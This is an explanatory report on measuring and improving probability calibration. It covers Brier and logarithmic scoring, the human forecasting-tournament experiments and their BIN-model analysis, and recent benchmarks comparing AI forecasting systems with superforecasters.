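# Improving the Calibration of AI Research Assistants with Methods from Human Forecasting Tournaments

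## What calibration is and how forecasts are scored

In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for future events, such as elections, and the organizers score those probabilities once the outcomes are known. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence services, began sponsoring a tournament among five university groups. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe the randomized experiments they ran during the tournament on training, teamwork and other ways to improve forecasts. Their group produced the best forecasts two years in a row. Language models now give probabilities too, and researchers have tried many of the same methods on them. Comparing the two sets of results requires a common measure of accuracy, and "accurate" can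 mean several different things.

In this report, an AI research assistant is a language model that searches for sources, reads them and reports estimates. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes one such system, which works in at most ten steps. At each step the model runs a search or opens a page, then updates a short record of its probability, the evidence for and against, and the open questions. One test question was whether the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, which it did not. In one run the estimate started at 50% and fell to 5% after a search suggested that attempts to rename places usually fail. It rose to 65% when the model found the presidential order behind the new name, then ended at 28% because the site used static map images that take years to update.

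A user might ask an AI research assistant how likely it is that a bill will pass before the end of the year, that a published drug result will hold up in a larger trial, or that a city's crime rate would have fallen without its new policing program. The answer to the first question will be known by the end of the year. Somebody has to pay for a trial to settle the second, and no observation can settle the third. All the scores described below require an outcome, so they apply directly only to resolved questions, those whose answer is known.

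### Calibration, resolution and coherence

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) repeats the standard definition of calibration, under which a forecaster is perfectly calibrated if events given probability p happen in a share p of cases. For example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. Resolution is how far a forecaster's probabilities separate the events that happen from those that do not. Probabilities are coherent if they obey the laws of probability, such as the rule that the chance of an event and the chance of its opposite sum to 1. People break these laws easily enough that Mellers and colleagues, in one of their training modules, warned forecasters against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 1.

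A forecaster can have any one of these properties without the other two. For example, someone who answers 30% to each of twenty questions, six of which turn out yes, is perfectly calibrated on that set but has zero resolution, because the forecast never varies. If the twenty include both "Will the bill pass this year?" and "Will the bill fail to pass this year?", the answers are also incoherent, because those two probabilities sum to 60% instead of 100%.

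A forecaster who says 60% before every event that happens and 50% before every event that does not has perfect resolution, because anyone who noticed the pattern could predict every outcome. The calibration is terrible, since events given 60% always happen and events given 50% never do. The forecasts are also incoherent, because the probabilities for the two questions about the bill sum to 110%. Coherence is the easiest of the three to achieve alone. A forecaster who gives every toss of a fair coin a 99% chance of heads and a 1% chance of tails is coherent, because the probabilities sum to 1. But the forecasts are badly calibrated, because heads comes up only half the time, and they have no resolution, because they are the same for every toss.

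Coherence is thus a weak guarantee, but it is the only one of the three that anyone can check on the question about the crime rate. This is why researchers use consistency checks, in which they ask a forecaster logically related questions and don't need to know the outcomes.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

Forecasts of yes-or-no events are usually scored with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

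The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, was after a measure that would not tempt forecasters to "hedge", meaning to state something other than what they thought would happen. Statisticians now call a score with this quality a proper scoring rule: its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the probability it actually holds. The proof for the Brier score takes two lines, which Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, set out. If the forecaster holds probability q and reports p, the expected score is

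q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term of the second line depends on the reported probability, and it reaches its minimum, zero, when p equals q. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening expects a score of 0.21 if they report 70% and 0.30 if they report 100%.

Many reasonable-looking scores fail this test, including the plain distance between forecast and outcome. A forecaster who believes 70% expects an average distance of 0.42 from reporting 70% but only 0.30 from reporting 100%, so exaggerating gives a better score. Prizes can also encourage misreporting, even when the underlying score is proper. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) explains that a reward that is not a linear function of a proper score is in general no longer proper. MacKay was leading a university department's 2010 World Cup prediction contest with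 a few games to go, and protected the lead by submitting more cautious probabilities than the calculated ones.

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. It is also proper, and *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces it to at least 1952. Its best value is 0, and higher is better. The logarithmic score penalizes extreme confidence in a wrong forecast more heavily than the Brier score does. Someone who gives 90% to an event that fails to happen gets a Brier score of 0.81 and a logarithmic score of −2.3. At 99%, the Brier score rises only to 0.98, while the logarithmic score doubles to −4.6. At 100%, the logarithmic score is minus infinity, which no number of good forecasts can offset. Murphy's system avoids this by limiting every submitted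 probability to between 2% and 98%. The choice of score need not change an experiment's conclusions. When Mellers and colleagues repeated their tournament analyses with the logarithmic score and a third proper score, the main results held.

Brier scores from the IARPA tournament and from most work on language models are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly. The tournament used Brier's original formula, which adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, "no" as well as "yes", and so runs from 0 to 2. On that scale, a 90% forecast scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it does not. Most work on language models uses the 0-to-1 form, which gives 0.01 and 0.81. For two-outcome questions, halving a tournament score converts it to the 0-to-1 scale, so a tournament score of 0.40 is equivalent to a language model's 0.20. Scores in this text are on the 0-to-1 scale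 unless it says otherwise.

Squared probabilities mean little to most readers, and Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, proposed the Brier Index as a remedy:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

Perfect foresight scores 100 on the index, always saying 50% scores 50, and a Brier score of 0.086 becomes 70.6. The index is not the percentage of questions a forecaster got right. Someone who says 51% for every event that happens and 49% for every event that doesn't gets the direction right every time but scores 51. The square root also stretches the top of the scale, so improving the Brier score by 0.01 adds 1.0 point to the index when the Brier score is near 0.25 and 1.6 points when it is near 0.10. The index is not strictly proper, although the original announcement said it was, and the three corrected that mistake in March 2026 after readers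 pointed it out. The distortion nearly vanishes when the average covers ten or more independent questions, and because the square root is taken after averaging, the index ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score.

### Splitting the Brier score

A single Brier score mixes calibration, resolution and the difficulty of the questions. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate them:

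Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty.

Computing the terms starts with sorting the forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the frequency with which its events happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the base rate, which is the share of all the events that happened. Both averages weight each group by its number of forecasts. The uncertainty term is the product of the base rate and one minus the base rate, so it doesn't depend on the forecasts.

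Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.8 to each of ten events, and six happen, then assigns 0.2 to each of ten other events, and two happen. Eight of the twenty events happened, so the base rate is 0.4.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events | Observed frequency | Squared gap to stated probability | Squared gap to base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
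| 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Average | | | | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the Brier score is 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.22. Averaging the twenty squared errors directly gives the same number.

If this forecaster had said 0.6 in place of 0.8, the calibration error would vanish and the score would fall to 0.20. The resolution would stay at 0.04, because the same events would still sit in the same two groups. Zhu and Ebert state the general rule: a statistical correction can always repair calibration, at least in principle, but it cannot add resolution. Better resolution takes new information or better reasoning about the information at hand. When a method improves a Brier score, it therefore matters a great deal which term moved. (The literature often labels the first term "reliability" or just "calibration", although a larger value means worse calibration.)

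*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested language models, without search, on questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. On about 1,500 questions that closed from the end of June 2025 onward, the score for Anthropic's model Claude Opus split into 0.012 − 0.034 + 0.215 = 0.193. Perfect recalibration, which adjusts the finished probabilities without forecasting again, would have lowered the score only to 0.181. Nearly all of the remaining error came from not knowing which events would happen.

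The uncertainty term also explains why a Brier score means little by itself. On a set of questions where half of the events happen, a forecaster who always states the base rate scores 0.25. On a set where one in twenty happens, the same strategy scores 0.0475. A score of 0.10 is therefore impressive on the first set but poor on the second. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of forecasting situations.

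Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out that the split suits repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain, but works poorly for a mixture of topics. This weakness matters for both tournaments and research assistants. Suppose half the questions in a pool are about rare disasters, with a base rate of 10%, and half are about incumbents winning elections, with a base rate of 60%. A forecaster who knows only those two base rates gets a resolution of 0.0625, higher than the forecaster in the table, despite being unable to distinguish one disaster from another or one election from another.

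### Calibration curves and expected calibration error

A calibration curve plots the same groups with the stated probability along the bottom and the observed frequency up the side. If a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. In the example, the point for 0.2 is on the diagonal, but the point for 0.8 is below it, at 0.6, so the forecaster was overconfident there. Few forecasters repeat the same probabilities, so researchers sort the forecasts into narrow bins. Mellers and colleagues used bins about five percentage points wide.

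Expected calibration error summarizes the curve as the average distance between stated probability and observed frequency, again weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. Here it is (0.5 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0) = 0.10. Papers on language models often report it. In one of Murphy's comparisons, on 80 questions, the search system had an expected calibration error of 0.083, compared with 0.117 for the estimates it started from.

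Both the curve and the number are unreliable when the sample is small. When a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten events an 80% chance each, there is about a one in eight chance that six or fewer will happen, so the gap in the table could easily be bad luck.

Even with unlimited data, forecasts can have a low calibration error and still be worthless. A forecaster who says 0.4 to all twenty questions in the example has a calibration error of zero, but also a resolution of zero, and the forecasts don't help anyone decide which of the twenty events to prepare for. They score 0.24, worse than the overconfident forecaster's 0.22. Brier warned from the start that a good match between stated and observed probabilities does not show how useful forecasts are. He noted that the most useful ones generally lie near 0 or 1. In his example of ten rain forecasts, the forecaster scored 0.19 on the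 0-to-2 scale, while stating the actual frequency of rain, 30%, every time would have scored 0.42.

### Log odds

Many formulas for combining and correcting forecasts use log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so its log odds are the logarithm of 4, or 1.39. For 20% the log odds are −1.39, and for 50% they are 0. Log odds of x correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

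Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. The jump from 5% to 65% in the WorldAtlas run adds 3.56, going from −2.94 to 0.62. That update is the right size if the new evidence was about 35 times as likely to turn up when the site was going to change its map as when it was not. A forecaster who simply adds overlapping evidence, such as two news stories drawn from one press release, counts it twice. When Murphy tried explicit addition, the best version multiplied each contribution by 0.35 to allow for this overlap.

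Multiplying the log odds of a finished forecast by a number above 1 moves the probability away from 50%, a correction called extremizing. The same scale can describe how people are miscalibrated. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells were cancerous. The analysis fitted a straight line from the log odds they stated to the log odds of the actual frequencies. A slope of 1 would mean that their confidence was about right. In one group the slope began at 0.29, so a stated 90% corresponded to a frequency of only about 65%, ignoring a small constant. After that group practiced while seeing an image classifier's cautious probabilities, the slope rose to 0.55, and a stated 90% corresponded to about 77%. The group's calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.041, and its resolution rose by 0.010.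 The analysis could not distinguish this gain in resolution from the gains of the groups that saw more confident displays.

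## What the human forecasting tournaments tested and found

The IARPA tournament ran from 2011 to 2015, in yearly rounds of about nine months. The agency wrote the questions, and each university group recruited its own forecasters and submitted a combined probability for every open question every day. The group that Mellers and colleagues describe was the Good Judgment Project. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that this group was so far ahead by the end of the second year that IARPA stopped funding the other four.

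IARPA wanted questions that mattered to US policy and were hard to predict. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. The forecasters were volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree, and 83% were men. Anyone who answered 25 questions in the first year earned $150 regardless of accuracy, but leaderboards displayed the best scores.

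### The experiments and their scores

In the first year, 1,593 people stated probabilities directly. Another 653 traded in a prediction market, which Mellers and colleagues leave out of their results. The researchers randomly assigned the 1,593 to nine conditions, which combined three training options with three ways of working. Some people got no training, and others took a 45-minute course in either probability or scenarios. The scenario course taught people to imagine more possible futures and lay them out in decision trees. Within each training group, some people worked alone, some worked alone but saw the distribution of other people's forecasts, and some joined online teams of up to 25. Because every training option was combined with every way of working, the researchers could separate the effect of training from the effect of how people worked. Team members also had lessons in explaining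 their forecasts and criticizing each other's, so the measured effect of teamwork includes the effect of those lessons.

In the second year, 943 people stated probabilities directly. The researchers kept only the probability course and dropped the condition in which people saw the crowd's forecasts. They also took the 60 best performers of the first year, roughly the top 2%, named them superforecasters and put them in five elite teams of 12.

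Over the two years, 199 questions closed after being open for an average of 102 days. The table gives average Brier scores for the questions that were open for at least a month, using the tournament's 0-to-2 scale, where answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.50. The scores are for individuals, before the project combined their forecasts and extremized the result.

| Condition | Year 1, first week | Year 1, middle two weeks | Year 1, last week | Year 2, first week | Year 2, middle two weeks | Year 2, last week |
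|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Saw the crowd's forecasts, no training | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 | – | – | – |
| Saw the crowd's forecasts, probability training | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 | – | – | – |
| Team, no training | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
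| Superforecasters | – | – | – | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Training and teamwork improved accuracy in both years, and seeing the crowd's forecasts gave part of the benefit of belonging to a team. One exception was that trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones in the first week of the second year's questions. The gains came from better resolution as well as better calibration, so adjusting the untrained group's probabilities afterward could not have produced all of them.

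The superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained people working alone were in its last. Their scores did not slip back toward the average in the second year, as they would have if their first-year scores had been mostly luck. But they were not randomly assigned to the elite teams, and no comparable group of top performers kept working alone, so their lead combines the skill they already had with whatever the elite teams added. They also worked much harder, averaging 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in the regular teams.

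A better forecasting method can still score worse on a single question. One question was whether government forces would be in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea before the end of 2011. The best forecasters started near 20%, the historical rate for a period of that length, and lowered their forecasts as months passed without one. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on that question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone.

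### What the training taught

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) followed the training experiment through all four years. The course never took more than an hour. From the third year on, its lessons formed the acronym CHAMPS KNOW. CHAMPS stood for six lessons in probabilistic reasoning: use comparison classes, hunt for the right information, adjust forecasts when news arrives, use mathematical models, conduct post-mortems and select which questions to work on. KNOW covered politics: know the power players, the norms of institutions, other perspectives and "wildcards", meaning surprises.

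A comparison class is a set of similar cases whose frequency gives a starting probability. Chang and colleagues illustrate the idea with the US intelligence judgment, made before the 2003 invasion, that Iraq very probably had weapons of mass destruction. About 13% of all countries and about 17% of those in the Middle East had such weapons or were suspected of having them. To raise the probability from 17% to 95%, an analyst would have needed evidence about 95 times as likely to turn up if Iraq had the weapons as if it did not.

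Forecasters with probability training did better than untrained ones in all four years. On the 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better, they averaged 0.38 against 0.42 in the first year, 0.34 against 0.39 in the second, 0.32 against 0.34 in the third and 0.35 against 0.38 in the fourth. The abstract reports a gain of 6 to 11%, although the second-year result was 12%. That is a large improvement from an hour of instruction, especially as the forecasts went on for months afterward.

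It is unclear which lesson produced the improvement, because everyone in the training condition took the whole course. In the fourth year, the researchers asked trained forecasters to tick the principles behind each explanation they wrote. Forecasts that cited comparison classes had an average score of 0.17 (lower is better), compared with 0.37 for trained forecasters' explanations that cited no principle and 0.49 for the untrained group. This suggests that comparison classes help, but forecasters chose when to cite a principle, and questions with an obvious comparison class may be easier. Forecasts that cited post-mortems had the worst average, 1.04. Chang and colleagues think this is probably because people conduct post-mortems after a forecast has gone wrong, and they don't conclude that post-mortems are harmful.

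In the first year, among people who answered more than 30 questions, the scenario course improved scores by 11% and the probability course by 10%. The courses had different contents, but both warned about common biases, which may explain much of the improvement. In the larger sample that Mellers and colleagues used, however, the probability course improved scores more. No group took an equally long course on something irrelevant, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the lessons and how much from feeling better prepared.

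### How confident the forecasters were

Moore and colleagues examined nearly 500,000 forecasts that 2,860 people made on 344 questions in the first three years. They measured confidence as the probability each person gave to the outcome they thought most likely. Confidence averaged 65.4%, and those outcomes occurred 63.3% of the time, so the forecasters were overconfident by 2.1 percentage points. Earlier studies, few of them about forecasting, had found average overconfidence of about 9 percentage points.

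Untrained people working alone were overconfident by 4.3 points. Training reduced this to 2.0, teamwork to 2.8, and both together to 0.7. Training worked mostly by lowering people's confidence, while teamwork worked by making them right more often. Untrained people were right 62.9% of the time in teams, compared with 60.7% when working alone.

Despite these averages, forecasts at the top of the scale were overconfident. About 8% of the forecasts expressed complete certainty, and only 84% of those came true. Forecasts made with 95% confidence came true more often, at 90%. The certain forecasts were least accurate soon after a question opened, when there was the most time for something to change.

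Even the untrained people working alone were better calibrated than earlier research would suggest, and Moore and colleagues could not establish why. Everyone in the experiment saw their scores regularly and had to give probabilities that added up to 100% across all the possible outcomes. Either practice might have helped, but neither varied between conditions, so the experiment can't measure their effects. People in their third year were no better calibrated than newcomers, despite all the feedback they had received.

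### Bias, information and noise

Calibration and resolution describe how good a set of forecasts is, but they don't explain how an intervention improved it. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a statistical model for explaining this, called the BIN model. Bias is a systematic tendency to set probabilities too high or too low. Information is the extent to which forecasts draw on signals that bear on the outcome, and noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome.

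In their example, someone tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. A forecaster who knows nothing else should say 25%. One who learns the result of the first toss should say 0% after tails and 50% after heads, and this variation reflects information. A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36%, which is bias. A forecaster who mistakes the result of an unrelated toss for that of the first also says 0% or 50%, but this variation is noise.

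On the 0-to-1 scale, the expected Brier scores are 0.188 for the forecaster who knows nothing, 0.125 for the informed one, 0.200 for the biased one and 0.250 for the noisy one. The informed forecaster gives each answer as often as the noisy one does, so nobody could tell them apart without knowing the outcomes.

For real questions, the model represents everything that determines the outcome as a normally distributed quantity Z*, with a variance of 1. The event happens if Z* is above zero. The forecaster's reading of the evidence is another normally distributed quantity, Z. Then

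bias = mean of Z − mean of Z*

information = covariance of Z and Z*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*.

The covariance measures how much the two quantities move together, and it equals 1 for an unbiased, noiseless forecaster who knows everything. The stated probability is Φ(Z/√(1 − information)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula assumes that forecasters don't know about their own bias and noise, because otherwise they would correct for them. Nobody can observe Z or Z* directly, and one forecast isn't enough to tell whether its error came from bias or noise, so the researchers estimate the three components from many people's forecasts on many questions.

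Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the tournament forecasts as they stood 30 days before each question resolved. They recoded the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, which happened about 19% of the time. The last three columns of the table give each component's contribution to the improvement, as a percentage of the comparison group's expected Brier score. Scores are on the 0-to-1 scale.

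| Comparison | Brier score | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, people alone | 0.21 → 0.19 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training, people in teams | 0.18 → 0.16 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Teamwork, untrained people | 0.22 → 0.18 | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Teamwork, trained people | 0.19 → 0.14 | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters compared with trained teams | 0.14 → 0.08 | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

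Noise reduction made the largest contribution in every comparison. This surprised the researchers, who had designed the training to correct biases such as neglecting base rates. Ordinary forecasters did overestimate the probability of change, a bias that teamwork reduced but training barely affected. Satopää and colleagues suspect that training instead gave people a finer sense of what probabilities mean, for example that 95% implies odds of 19 to 1 while 90% implies only 9 to 1.

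The result is surprising partly because of how the BIN model defines bias and noise. Random error tends to push forecasts too far from the base rate, so the model counts overconfidence as noise, not bias. The drop in overconfidence that Moore and colleagues found after training therefore counts as a drop in noise, although most psychologists would call overconfidence a bias. The model also counts any variation it can't attribute to information as noise, which could include systematic errors that the model leaves out. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge this risk, though the model recovered the right values when they tested it on simulated forecasts.

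### The argument for using these methods on language models

The case for expecting a method from the tournament to work on a language model rests on three premises:

1. The method makes people more accurate by removing a certain error.
2. Language models make the same error.
3. The method removes that error in language models too.

If all three are true, the method should make language models more accurate. If any of them is false, the human evidence gives no reason to expect this, though the method might still help a model in some other way.

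The BIN results cast doubt on the first premise, because they suggest that the training removed a different error from the one its designers expected. Some of the benefit may also have come from people caring more or trying harder, rather than from correcting errors of reasoning. Satopää and colleagues suggest that team members made less erratic forecasts because a confident mistake in front of colleagues could lower their status, and the superforecasters kept returning to their questions. A method that works by increasing motivation or effort might do nothing for a language model, which could revise its forecast every hour if someone paid for the computing.

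Evidence is mixed on whether language models make the same errors as human forecasters. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 yes-or-no questions that had since been resolved. All three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This bias resembles the human tendency to expect too much change, though a "yes" does not always mean a change. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) likewise found that models' errors in predicting scientific advances were systematic rather than random. Most of the models leaned strongly toward one answer when judging whether an advance was feasible. The tournament's methods worked mainly by reducing noise, so they would have less error to remove if such systematic errors dominate.

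Whether a model shows human-like forecasting biases can also depend on the model and on how far ahead it is forecasting. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which models predicted the next values in a series of numbers. Smaller models behaved like people, expecting highs and lows to last longer than they did. The large models tested, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, were largely rational about the near future but showed human-like biases further ahead. Newer models have since superseded all three.

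The same remedy can affect people and models differently, even when they share an error. Detailed information about how the series worked made the models' forecasts more biased, while an earlier experiment had found that such information left people's forecasts unchanged. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (November 2026) reports that asking models for several estimates instead of one does not reduce bias uniformly. A course on comparison classes may also be new to a volunteer but not to a language model, because the model's training text probably included the same advice.

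A better score does not show whether a method removed the error it was meant to remove. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one language model with five different scoring rules and analyzed the results with the BIN model. Copies with similar overall scores had different combinations of bias, information and noise.

Averaging could fail to correct a language model's error even when that error is noise. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise in the tournament data. It can do this because different people misread the evidence in different ways, and their mistakes partly cancel. Averaging several runs of a language model also removes some of the variation between its answers. But if the model misreads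 a news report the same way in every run, the average contains the same mistake. In the BIN model, that mistake still counts as noise if it is unrelated to the outcome and has no consistent direction across questions.

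## How well language models forecast, and how far the measurements can be trusted

How much a tournament method can improve a language model's forecasts depends on how accurate the model already is and which errors it makes. By late 2026, the best AI forecasting systems were about as accurate as top human forecasters on questions that resolve within weeks or months. Most of the evidence comes from two ongoing comparisons, ForecastBench and FutureEval.

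### ForecastBench

ForecastBench tests AI systems on questions about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Each round has 500 questions. Half are market questions, which come from forecasting sites such as Polymarket. One example is whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The other half are dataset questions, which software generates from regularly updated data. A typical one asks whether a company's share price will be higher on a certain date than it is now.

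The human forecasts come from 39 superforecasters, who answered one round of questions in July 2024. The AI systems have mostly answered later questions, so the benchmark adjusts scores for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the squared error of the market price from the squared error of the forecast. If the price implies a 70% chance and the event happens, the market's squared error is 0.09. A forecaster who said 80% has a squared error of 0.04 and an adjusted score of −0.05, where a negative score means the forecaster beat the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so the benchmark estimates their difficulty statistically.

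In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. The top system came from Cassi AI, a company whose software splits a question into sub-questions, searches for news, collects forecasts from several language models and has another model produce the final probability. Its one-sided p-value was 0.41, which means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two submissions from xAI, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's submission.

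A small sample can produce a high p-value even when two forecasters differ in accuracy, and only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August. The institute described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead, and warned that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time.

The AI systems did best on dataset questions, which reward looking up large amounts of data and working out base rates. On a preliminary ranking that uses only these questions, 17 submissions were ahead of the superforecasters. Cassi's system also scored better than the superforecasters on market questions, which more often concern one-off events. It was the first AI system to do so.

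The institute planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in fall 2026 but appears to have published no results from them by early December. On 19 November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July announcement as evidence that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions.

### Professionals against bots

The forecasting platform Metaculus recruits human forecasters for each comparison with bots in its FutureEval series. The bots are programs that use language models to research questions and submit forecasts. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions about events between January and May. Ten professionals, whom Metaculus selects for their record on the platform, answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots could not see the professionals' forecasts.

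Metaculus picked the ten best bots using only the questions that the professionals did not answer. A bot therefore couldn't join the team by being lucky on the shared questions. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus took the median forecast of each team, then computed

score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professionals' probability),

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. If the bots gave it 70% and the professionals gave it 80%, the score is −13.4. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well.

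| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the summer score and the two-sided p-value of 0.935 used to calculate its interval. A score of −20.03 means that the bot team typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower than the professionals did. In summer 2026, the difference was 0.3%. The interval rules out a gap as large as the one in mid-2025, but either the professionals or the bots could still be several points better.

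The scores got worse between late 2024 and mid-2025 even though language models were improving, which suggests how much the choice of questions in one season can affect the scores. People still led the individual rankings in summer 2026. The four most accurate forecasters were all human professionals, although bots took four of the next six places.

These results describe specialized systems, and a general-purpose assistant may do worse. Metaculus also ran 65 bots that used the same simple prompt with different language models, and the best of them came 18th in the spring tournament. In all eight pairs of bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned, the bot that reasoned more scored higher. Alexander estimates that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialized forecasters.

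AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, where they compete directly with human forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer Cup in August. De Neufville, who works with the forecasting company Preseen, considers such results more like exhibitions than stringent tests. A Cup has only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, so luck has a large effect on who finishes near the top.

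### Objections to the parity claim

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, replied to the ForecastBench announcement the same month. Its reply, *Not So Fast*, objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts date from July 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they normally discuss their forecasts and update them often. In the IARPA tournament, teams were more accurate than individuals.

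The age of the superforecasters' forecasts matters because ForecastBench uses market prices to compare different sets of questions. On their 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market, so their adjusted score is −0.017. Cassi's is −0.022. Comparing these adjusted scores is fair only if beating the market by a given amount is as hard in 2026 as it was in 2024. The comparison understates Cassi's performance if markets have become more accurate since then, and overstates it if they have become less accurate. New human forecasts on current questions would remove this problem.

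FutureEval answers much of the objection about teamwork, because its professionals could read and comment on each other's forecasts and were still only 0.26 points ahead in the summer. In July, Good Judgment could point out that Metaculus's professionals had won every published comparison by a large margin. The spring result, which Metaculus published in September, showed a much smaller gap.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that the comparison was unfair to the AI systems because it set one model's forecast against the median of many superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any one of them. The objection is reasonable for single models, but it applies less to Cassi's system, which combines forecasts from several.

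The published scores can also mislead anyone who compares them across dates. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index, where higher is better. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although none of their forecasts had changed. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, traced the drop to the way the benchmark calculates the index. It adds the average squared error of the market on all resolved questions back to the adjusted score, which in August gave

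100 × (1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)) = 75.6.

The first number under the square root was about 0.056 in April. It rose as the questions became harder, which lowered everyone's index. The superforecasters' apparent decline since April therefore does not show that they got worse. Cassi's system scored 76.6 on the same date in August, so its one-point lead is a fair reading of the benchmark.

### What market prices contribute

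For each market question, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before forecasts are due. A system could therefore get a respectable score by copying that price. According to Good Judgment, an earlier post by the Forecasting Research Institute showed that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

Dominus, a pseudonymous analyst, calculated that submitting the displayed price unchanged would have scored 70.9 on the Brier Index as of 11 August. The benchmark runs its own baseline models both with and without the price in the prompt. Their median score was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50%. Nearly all of these models' apparent skill came from the price, and they would have scored higher by copying it.

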